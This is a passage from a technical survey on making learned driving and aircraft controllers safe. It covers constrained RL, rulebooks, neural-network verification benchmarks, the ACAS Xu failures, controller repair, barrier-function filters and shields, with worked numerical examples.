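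Part of the difficulty may be that the simulator records a cost only when the car hits something. Tetteh and Fleming tried to supply earlier warnings with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description. The share of episodes above four times the limit fell from 32 to 19 percent in the densest traffic but rose from 14 to 33 percent in the lightest. They checked the timing on the racetrack, where the ratings did not rise before collisions. Even a perfect warning would have helped the multiplier little, because it responds only to averages over thousands of steps.

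Yang and colleagues compared controllers in six tests that combined a real electric car with simulated traffic. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in four of them. A Lagrangian version of another learning algorithm and a conventional controller with no learning were each unsafe in two. Yang and colleagues' own method, which replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a budget for deviating from the planned path and speed, was safe in all six. It searches for the smallest budget at which a network still predicts no collision. They trained each policy only once, so luck may explain some of the differences.

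The cost may also fail to measure the harm. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The average cost was 0.00, but the collision rate was 0.233. Plain PPO, which has no constraint, had a collision rate of 0.262, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

A low collision rate can also mislead if the car barely moves. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), one baseline reached a fairly low rate of 0.083 in CARLA by almost standing still, while another averaged 25 kilometres an hour and had a collision rate of 0.293. Measures of constraint violation therefore mean little without the distance the car covered.

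### Comparing trajectories with a rulebook

Unless the designer sets several cost limits, every kind of harm still counts toward one total. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking the harms instead. They worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, which used the idea in its cars. Each rule r assigns a trajectory x a number r(x), which is zero if x obeys the rule and grows with the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

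Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, some higher-priority rule exists that x violates less. One of Censi and colleagues' examples has four paths past an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

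Not being blocked has the highest priority and length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with no ranking between them. Path b beats a because getting past the obstacle outranks the extra length. Path c beats d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Paths b and c are incomparable because b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the only rule ranked above those two. The planner may choose either. If the designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, b becomes the best path, and with the opposite ranking c does.

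When a designer ranks all the rules in a single line, they form a lexicographic order, where a lower rule matters only when the options tie on every higher rule. Designers can also give rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum. They can leave rules unranked when nobody has settled the priority between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of unranked rules.

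### ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on this idea. It has 19 rules in seven groups, from collisions through lane keeping and clearance to progress and comfort. Ranking the groups is more manageable than ranking the 19 rules individually, which have more than 10³⁵ possible orders.

The benchmark's 200 common scenarios place the tested car near two other cars, and half of them add a pedestrian. An algorithm picked them from several thousand combinations of manoeuvres and positions so that every combination it left out resembles one it kept. Another 27 scenarios are near-accidents based on collision reports filed in California. A language model turned the reports into simulation programs, and people then corrected the programs.

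Chang and colleagues checked their ranking against human judgement, using an existing dataset in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The hand-set ranking agreed with the human preference on 80.9 percent of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such judgements, reached 82.3 percent. A typical annotator agreed with the group only about 84 percent of the time, so one fixed ranking had little room to do better.

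Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate order of groups to each scenario. Their algorithm keeps the safety-critical group at the top and tries swapping each pair of the others. It keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the human choices, and repeats until no swap helps. Agreement rose to 86 percent, though this appears to be measured on the same judgements that guided the swaps. In one scenario, where pedestrians walk up close to the car, the default order favoured swerving to keep clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Limitations in the dataset forced them to leave out progress and comfort, so the agreement figures don't measure how much delay people would accept for safety.

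Chang and colleagues tested a hand-written planner that follows a given path and a policy trained with PPO. For each scenario, a program ran 30 variations, directing its search towards those in which the controller broke rules. In the common scenarios, the learned policy broke at least one rule in 97 percent of runs without a pedestrian and 98 percent with one, compared with 77 and 86 percent for the planner. Because the program searched for failures and even a breach of a comfort rule counts, these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary traffic.

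The results differ when violations are scored by severity. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of lower-priority rules, and add up the weights of the broken rules. In a strict ranking, breaking one rule then always counts for more than breaking all the rules below it. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the learned policy's severity score averaged 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner's averaged 0.47. The benchmark can combine the rules into a single score this way because it records only whether the car broke each rule, so a light scrape counts as much as a crash at full speed.

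### Training with ranked objectives

ScenicRules applies its ranking to finished drives, whereas *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking while the policy learns and drives. That ranking puts safety first (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

Their algorithm, Pr-IQN, extends the implicit quantile network (IQN), which predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. Pr-IQN makes a separate prediction for each objective. Starting with safety, it discards actions that are clearly worse than another and passes near-ties to the next objective. The car then picks at random from the remaining actions. During training, Pr-IQN also computes the predictions for each objective as if later actions will come from the remaining set, so the policy doesn't learn to favor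 actions whose predicted progress depends on driving dangerously later.

Safety overrides lower-ranked objectives only when one action is clearly safer, because under strict priority the car might never move. Suppose the predicted safety returns, in standard units, are −0.2, 0 and 0.1 for braking in bad, middling and good cases, and −1.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for driving on. The algorithm takes the best value in each case, which gives −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and averages how far each action falls below these values. The average is 0.07 for braking and 0.30 for driving on, a difference of 0.23. With a tolerance of 0.2, the algorithm chooses braking. With a tolerance of 0.4, it treats the two actions as equally safe and may use a lower-ranked objective to choose between them.

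Abouelazm and colleagues trained the policies in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights or signs, and tested them on three unseen intersections. The first baseline was an ordinary IQN trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. The second was an ensemble version with as many output branches as Pr-IQN, to check whether a larger network explained the gains. The third, MA-IQN, kept the objectives separate but chose actions by their plain average. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that succeeded.

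| Traffic density | IQN | Ensemble | MA-IQN | Pr-IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 / 74 | 27 / 70 | 40 / 59 | 18 / 82 |
| 0.75 | 47 / 51 | 45 / 53 | 62 / 37 | 31 / 68 |
| 1.0 | 54 / 43 | 49 / 50 | 60 / 39 | 35 / 64 |

Pr-IQN did best at every density, but it still collided in more than a third of runs in the heaviest traffic. MA-IQN did worst, which suggests that splitting the score doesn't help if the car then averages the parts. However, a plain average also discards the weights that the ordinary IQN used.

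Ranking alone was not enough either. When Abouelazm and colleagues kept the ranking but compared actions by their average worst-case returns, collisions rose to between 45 and 74 percent. Tightening the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced collisions from 51 to 35 percent in the heaviest traffic. A variant that applied the ranking only when choosing actions, not in the training targets, collided slightly less often than the version in the table at all three traffic densities, but left the road more often. These small differences may be due to chance, because each version had only three training runs.

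### What designers still decide

The intersection results are the best evidence here that training on several ranked scores can produce safer driving than training on one weighted sum, but they come from a single kind of task in one simulator. The experiments with constraints are less encouraging, since many of the trained policies violated the constraints or met them by hardly driving.

Both approaches replace the choice of a crash penalty with other choices. With a limit, someone must decide what counts toward it and how high to set it. With a ranking, someone must order the rules, choose the tolerance and define how to measure each violation. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision at least slows down. They also describe a rulebook that ranks crashes for which the car is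 at fault above other crashes. Under that rulebook, the car would hit an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, even if hitting the obstacle would hurt more people.

Small details of a rule's definition can change which trajectory ranks higher. Chang and colleagues' rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the car's whole outline. When they applied it only to the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons. But a regulator or a passenger could read and dispute a definition like this, unlike a crash penalty of 1 point.

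Neither approach stops a trained policy from choosing a dangerous action. That takes a proof about the policy or a run-time filter.

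## Computer proofs about trained controllers

A proof about a controller has to cover every input in some range, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Even a single distance reading can take infinitely many values, so verifiers calculate with whole sets of inputs at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the leading verifiers does this. The user gives each input a lower and an upper limit, which together define a box. The verifier then calculates limits on the network's output that hold everywhere in the box. If every output within those limits meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the box.

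### A proof by hand

Consider a controller with one input and two neurons. The input x is the spare gap to the car ahead, meaning the distance beyond the safe gap, in tens of metres. The output y is an acceleration in metres per second squared. Each neuron does a small calculation and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), y = h₁ − h₂.

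This car holds its speed until it has 10 metres to spare. Its acceleration then rises with the spare distance, reaches 1 metre per second squared at 20 metres, and stays there for larger gaps. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2 when x is between 0 and 4.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ similarly lies between 0 and 2. This gives an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3 on the difference, far above 1.2. The bound is loose because h₁ is 3 only when x is 4, while h₂ is 0 only when x is 2 or less, and no single x meets both conditions.

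Better methods keep x in the formulas by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between −1 and 3, ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points, so h₁ ≤ 0.75x. For a line below the second neuron, the verifier can choose any slope between 0 and 1. With 0.75, it gets h₂ ≥ 0.75(x − 2) = 0.75x − 1.5. Subtracting gives

y ≤ 0.75x − (0.75x − 1.5) = 1.5.

A slope of 1 would have given a bound of 2, and a slope of 0 a bound of 3, so alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. The bound of 1.5 is still too high, so the verifier splits the box at x = 2. In the lower half, x − 2 is never positive, so h₂ is exactly 0. The line above the first neuron becomes 0.5x, so y is at most 1. In the upper half, neither neuron's sum is negative, so y = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1. This completes the proof, because y stays below the limit of 1.2 in both halves.

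Combining bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. In a larger network, alpha-beta-CROWN starts from the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. It can process tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor. Before attempting a proof, it usually searches for an input that breaks the property, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in the time allowed, the result is "unknown".

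### Why some proofs take too long

Every neuron whose sum can be positive or negative may double the number of cases to consider, so two such neurons give up to four cases and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate most of these cases, though no known method does so for every network.

The general problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly checks it. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 0 for false or 1 for true, and take the condition "a or b or not c". It fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such neuron per condition, the outputs add up to 0 only if the inputs satisfy every condition. Extra neurons can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that always determined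 quickly whether the total can be 0 could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP.

This is a worst-case result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how verifiers perform on less contrived problems. The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, decided 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on four of the 24 benchmarks.

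| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

Network size alone doesn't determine how difficult a benchmark is. The last benchmark has the largest networks in the table, but only five numbers vary: the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The photograph benchmark is harder partly because its designers removed the problems that a simple method could solve. On another benchmark, whose designer chose difficult problems, the winner decided only 38 of 60.

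For photographs, the usual property to prove is that the network's label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. Such a proof doesn't show that a car brakes for pedestrians. To prove that, a verifier would need a range of inputs to check, and nobody can describe all images of pedestrians with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel.

A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They counted one such answer from the winner and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a written proof that a separate program can check.

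### From one decision to several seconds

For a closed-loop proof, the verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds. It bounds the actions the network could choose from those states, then uses the equations of motion to calculate the set of states the system could be in when the network next acts. It repeats this with the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period covered. If one does, the result is usually undecided, because the sets are over-approximations and may include states the real system never reaches.

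The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a car's speed is within 1 metre per second of its target, and the controller removes half of the error at each step. An error x becomes x − 0.5x, so after one step it is at most 0.5. If the verifier calculates the range of errors, from −1 to 1, and the range of corrections, from −0.5 to 0.5, but does not record which correction belongs to which error, it has to allow for an error of 1.5. After ten steps, the true error is less than a thousandth of a metre per second, while the calculated limit is about 58 metres per second.

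Good tools avoid most of this growth by recording how each action depends on the state. But they still have to approximate the network and any nonlinear physics, and each step starts with the excess from the step before. Marzari and colleagues point out that the results become more conservative as the period gets longer. Splitting the starting set helps but requires more calculations.

### Five seconds behind a braking car

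Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks, including the car-following problem described earlier. Its controller has five layers of 20 neurons, with fewer than 2,000 parameters in total. Ten times a second, it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the leader and the relative speed. It then outputs an acceleration command c. The car's actual acceleration a follows the command with a short delay:

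da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where v is the speed and the last term represents air drag. The leader obeys the same equation with a command of −2. The follower must keep the same safe distance as before, 10 + 1.4v, for five seconds.

CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, followed the set of possible states through all 50 decisions and proved the property in 3.2 seconds. The other three tools took 0.1 to 2.9 seconds, although the fastest treated the controller as acting continuously instead of ten times a second.

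The proof rules out a controller that speeds up dangerously during the five seconds it covers, but not one that never brakes. In the worst starting state, the gap is 79 metres, the leader travels at 32 metres per second and the follower at 30.2. According to the benchmark's equations, the leader covers about 139 metres in five seconds. A follower that held its speed would cover 151 metres, leaving a gap of 67 metres when the rule requires 52. It would break the rule only after more than six seconds.

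### Undecided and unsafe cases

In one benchmark, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons steers one spacecraft towards another, under a speed limit that falls as they get closer. CORA could not determine whether the spacecraft always obeys the limit. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of possible states CORA calculated grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds covered. JuliaReach, another of the tools, completed a proof only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Some starting states are also close to the limit. At the closest starting distance, 99 metres, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 2 percent is enough to exceed the limit.

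Violations can be much quicker to find. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot always chose the worst one, only the slowest descent was safe. Each verdict took less than a quarter of a second.

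These violations happen at least 15 seconds before the aircraft would meet, so they are not collisions. An "unsafe" verdict also doesn't always reveal a fault in the networks, because a violation may be unavoidable from the starting states. In the benchmark, the highest starting point is 133 feet above the other aircraft, and the pilot can pull up at no more than a third of the acceleration of gravity. From that height, an aircraft in the fastest descent is 110 feet above the other after one second and 97 feet after two, even if the pilot pulls up as hard as the benchmark allows, so no advice could have prevented the violation.

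### Training a network to be provable

Sasaki and colleagues also report a comparison of training methods. Two networks of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, steer a simulated robot past an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the training algorithm adjusted the weights using a set of possible states around each training state instead of that single state. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the ordinary network safe and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool based on alpha-beta-CROWN, had to divide the box of starting states into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could prove only the set-trained network safe.

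Both networks do the task safely, so in this case training changed how hard the proof was without changing how safe the robot was. That is still useful because a developer can choose the training method but can't do much about the verifier's limits.

Such training can reduce performance, however. Ladner and colleagues report figures for image classifiers trained to be provably resistant to small pixel changes. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, a network trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 84 percent of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier could prove its answer stable for 66 percent. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, these figures fell to 57 and 35 percent. Proving that a network's answers are stable would not make a car safe if it misread nearly half of what it encountered.

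### The distance to production driving models

The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Driving companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but end-to-end driving models take far more inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and these models need a stream of images. The largest network in VNN-COMP, a 2014 design with 138 million parameters, is about 70,000 times the size of the cruise controller, even though it only labels one such image at a time.

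Faster verifiers alone would not close this gap. A closed-loop proof for a camera-based car also needs a model of what the camera would record after each action, such as the image generator that Akinwande and colleagues used for emergency braking. A learned planner that takes a short list of positions and speeds, like Motional's, is closer to what the tools can handle. But a proof about it would assume that the perception system reports those positions and speeds correctly.

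### ACAS Xu and the choice of property

The best-known test networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to select no turn or a weak or strong turn to either side.

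In 2017, researchers published ten properties that these networks should have. One requires a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of about two minutes per problem, three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property. The property held in 139 and failed in 47.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. None requires the aircraft to avoid a collision, which is the purpose of the system. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. Their assumptions were generous: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

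Bak and Tran avoided bounding the networks by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. This leaves a finite list of inputs that a computer can try one by one. Their algorithm starts with every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, and works backwards one second at a time. If it reaches a starting point outside the system's range of about 18 kilometres, the rounded system is unsafe, and the researchers replay that flight with the original networks to see whether they fail too.

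The search found failures in the original networks, usually within a minute. In one case, the aircraft is slow, and the instruction to turn comes too late even though it is given as soon as the intruder is in range. In another, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. A third failure may come from the way the networks represent direction. A few seconds before the near-collision, the angle to the intruder passes the point where 180 degrees becomes −180. The intruder's relative position has hardly changed, but the input jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

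Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a real near-collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed it. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. The fastest aircraft in those encounters was flying at 343 feet per second. Such simulations also tend to compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total and still cause some collisions, as with the intruder from behind.

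The single-decision properties were useful, since 47 of the checks exposed faults. But even if every check had passed, these near-collisions would still have been possible. The rule about an intruder directly ahead, for example, doesn't apply to one approaching from behind. Engineers who choose a property should therefore start from the harm they want to prevent, and then check what else the property allows. A property that covers several seconds can still be inadequate, as the cruise benchmark shows. It also helps to ask whether an obviously bad controller would satisfy the property, and whether any controller could.

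Doshi-Velez and Kim gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs no explanation. The jump in the angle suggests that an explanation may be needed once neural networks give the advice. The search found the near-collision without insight into the network, but someone had to look at the inputs and decisions together to find a likely cause.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

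A developer whose controller fails a proof can retrain it, but this changes the whole network and may introduce new faults. The developer can instead block the last action before the crash, but this often comes too late. Suppose a car is approaching another car, which is moving at a steady speed, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. If the car behind can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed in time. If the gap is only 8 metres, the car will crash whatever it does next, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

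*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ReachECO. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The controllers in the paper are trained with the same gradient methods as an ordinary neural network but compile exactly into Boolean circuits made mainly of small lookup tables. The verifier can read off the action for each cell instead of bounding a network's output, so it only has to over-approximate the physics.

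The repair works as follows.

1. ReachECO calculates the reachable states step by step. It stops when some of them could become unsafe, or could enter a region from which it already knows that a crash is unavoidable.
2. It looks for a different action at that point that avoids the danger.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps. It continues backwards in this way, adding one step to the required safe period each time.
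4. Different failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A solver therefore looks for one action per cell that fixes all the failures together, and prefers actions close to the original ones. If it finds no such combination, ReachECO goes further back.
5. ReachECO changes only the affected cells, then resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the change could influence.

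Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends. Any controller it returns is safe for the whole period covered, given the assumed physics. The period can be unlimited if the calculated set of states stops growing. The procedure may end with "unknown" even if a safe controller exists, because the over-approximation can make a safe action look dangerous. But if ReachECO considers every available action and the solver has enough time, it will find a repair whenever the over-approximation is precise enough to show that one is safe.

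Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In the first, a car follows a leader that holds a steady speed, and the only rule is not to hit it. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proof covers about 96 percent of the states where the car is within 100 metres of the leader and closing in, but can still avoid a crash. When they also supplied the exact region where a crash is unavoidable, repairs took about 2 seconds and changed 8 percent of the controller's behaviour. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures until it passed took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent of its behaviour.

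The second task was spacecraft docking, using three newly trained controllers instead of the network for which CORA gave no conclusive result. ReachECO certified all three up to the point of docking. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the third task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then completed the proof. The test runs almost never entered some of those cells. The cells may contain a rare danger that the tests missed, or the apparent danger may come only from the over-approximation. The repair is safe in either case, but if the danger isn't real, it changes harmless behaviour just to complete the proof.

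All three systems have only a few state variables, and the search becomes slow when the fatal action comes many steps before the crash. Knowing which states make a crash unavoidable shortens it. On a smaller version of the car-following task, repairs took 163 seconds when ReachECO kept no record of such states, 29 when it learned them along the way and 3 when it had the exact set of them from the start. When the car ahead holds a steady speed, a simple braking formula gives that set. Most systems have no such formula, which is one reason researchers train a second network, called a certificate, to separate the safe states from the rest.

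## Proofs that rest on certificates and run-time filters

A verifier can handle a cruise controller with a hundred neurons, but not a driving model that turns a stream of camera images into a path. To prove such a car safe, engineers can treat the large model as a black box and add a simpler component that checks each action the model proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. The proof then has to cover only this component and its assumptions about the world, however badly the model drives.

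### A backup controller and a switch

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes a standard form of this idea, the Simplex architecture from the 1990s. An advanced controller does most of the driving and is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A much simpler baseline controller performs a single task, such as braking to a stop without hitting anything. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical and switches back when the danger has passed.

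The proof must show that the baseline controller keeps the car safe from every state in some set, and that the module always switches to it before the car leaves that set. The advanced controller can be a neural network of any size.

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives another reason to check actions while the car drives. Engineers who verified a policy in advance would have to determine every traffic situation the car could meet, and repeat the work after each update. A run-time check has to cover only the current situation. The hard part is finding the set of states from which the backup still works.

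### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes this set with a single number. The function h gives each state x a value that is positive when the car has room to spare, zero when it can only just avoid a crash, and negative when it is too late. To qualify, the car must have an available action in every state with h(x) ≥ 0 that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −k h(x),

where k is a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. With k = 1 per second, a car with a margin of 20 metres can lose it at no more than 20 metres per second, and a car with no margin can't lose any more. The margin therefore never becomes negative.

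In the earlier example of a car closing in on a leader that moves at a steady speed, the car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of w, it needs w²/10 metres to match the leader's speed, so with a gap of d a suitable function is h = d − w²/10. If the car accelerates at u, the gap shrinks at rate w and the closing speed grows at rate u, which gives dh/dt = −w − wu/5. With k = 1, the inequality becomes

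u ≤ 5 (h/w − 1).

The filter picks the action u that satisfies this limit and minimises (u − u_policy)², the squared distance from the policy's proposed action. The table shows the result for a closing speed of 10 metres per second when the policy proposes an acceleration of 1.

| Gap (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) | Action after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
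| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

If the policy proposes to brake at 3 when the gap is 15 metres, the filter changes nothing. A larger k makes the filter intervene later. With k = 2, the limit at 15 metres is 0 instead of −2.5, so the car can get closer before it has to brake, but then has to brake harder.

This filter doesn't protect the car if the leader brakes, because h assumes the leader's speed stays constant. The inequality also describes continuous motion, but a computer updates the action in steps, so a real filter needs an extra margin to cover the time between updates.

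### Learned certificates

When no simple formula for h exists, a trained neural network can take its place. Researchers also train networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, which prove stability instead of safety. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If the closed loop takes state x to state g(x), the condition is

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x except the target.

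A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl behaves this way, with its height as V.

Training makes the network satisfy the condition at the states in the training data, but a single violation between those states invalidates the proof. For example, if a system halves its error x at each step, the function V = x² is a valid certificate because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. A trained network might match x² except near x = 0.5, where it rises to 1.2. A step from 1 to 0.5 then raises V from 1 to 1.2. The system is still stable, and only the certificate is wrong. A similar error in a barrier function could label a state as safe when failure from it is unavoidable, and the filter would then let the car enter that state.

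The certificate therefore needs its own proof. Li and colleagues combine the physics, the controller and the certificate into one function and calculate bounds on it over a whole box of states, using the same method that verifies a network alone. One of their examples has two state variables, each between −2 and 2, and requires V to fall by at least 10 percent per step. It allows a tolerance of one millionth because V cannot fall any further at the target. The full proof must also show that the system stays in the box, because the verifier checks only the states inside it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, developers can add it to the training data and try again.

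In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) include the verifier's bounds in training. They trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, together with a certificate that nearby flight paths converge at an exponential rate. Training and verification took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation time.

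This speed depended on careful algebra. In one small example, two ways of writing the same quantity give calculated ranges of −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. The proof requires a value no greater than zero, so it succeeds only with the second form. A theorem also reduces the number of matrices to check for the quadrotor from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024. The certificate helps the drone follow a planned path, but somebody still has to plan a path that avoids obstacles.

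Certificates for city driving are much harder to verify because the state includes the surrounding traffic. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) define one region of states from which an existing driving policy stays safe forever, and a second from which a corrected policy could still return to the first. They prove that corrections in the second region keep the car safe if both regions are known exactly. In practice, two neural networks estimate the regions, and the correction starts and stops when the estimates cross chosen thresholds.

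Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated city scenarios. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The corrections repaired 117 of these failures but caused 13 new ones, leaving 140. Ordinary retraining on the same data repaired almost as many but made about 590 previously safe scenarios unsafe. The corrected policy's remaining failures show that the theorem guarantees little when unverified estimates replace the exact regions.

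In one repaired scenario, the car approaches a red light as another car enters from the side. The original policy slows the car, and the two cars collide. The corrected policy speeds it up, and it passes with about half a metre to spare. The other car follows a recorded path and can't react. The count of repaired scenarios is based only on collisions and leaving the drivable area.

### Shields

A shield also blocks unsafe actions, but its designers calculate in advance which actions are safe, using a model with a finite number of states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one of which gives an absolute guarantee. For that version, the designers treat the surroundings as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. They mark the crash states as unsafe, then work backwards and mark every state from which the opponent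 can force a crash. The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of all marked states.

In one example, a drone flies between buildings in a wind that may push it sideways. A cell beside a building is dangerous if, whichever way the drone moves, the wind could carry it into the wall. Worst-case analysis gives rare gusts the same weight as common breezes, so it can rule out every useful route.

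The other version uses probabilities. Let mₙ(s) be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe, and m₀(s) is 0 otherwise. For the remaining states, the risk of an action a is the average over the possible next states s′:

rₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × mₙ₋₁(s′),

and mₙ(s) is the smallest of these risks. The shield allows action a if its risk is at most a chosen threshold ε.

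This calculation assumes that the system acts as safely as possible after the current step, which a learned policy may not do. In a four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, action A is always safe and action B leads to a crash with probability 0.1 each time. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield allows B at every step, because the risk from that step onward is only 0.1 if the policy chooses A afterward. A policy can therefore choose B all four times, which gives it a crash probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be too cautious.

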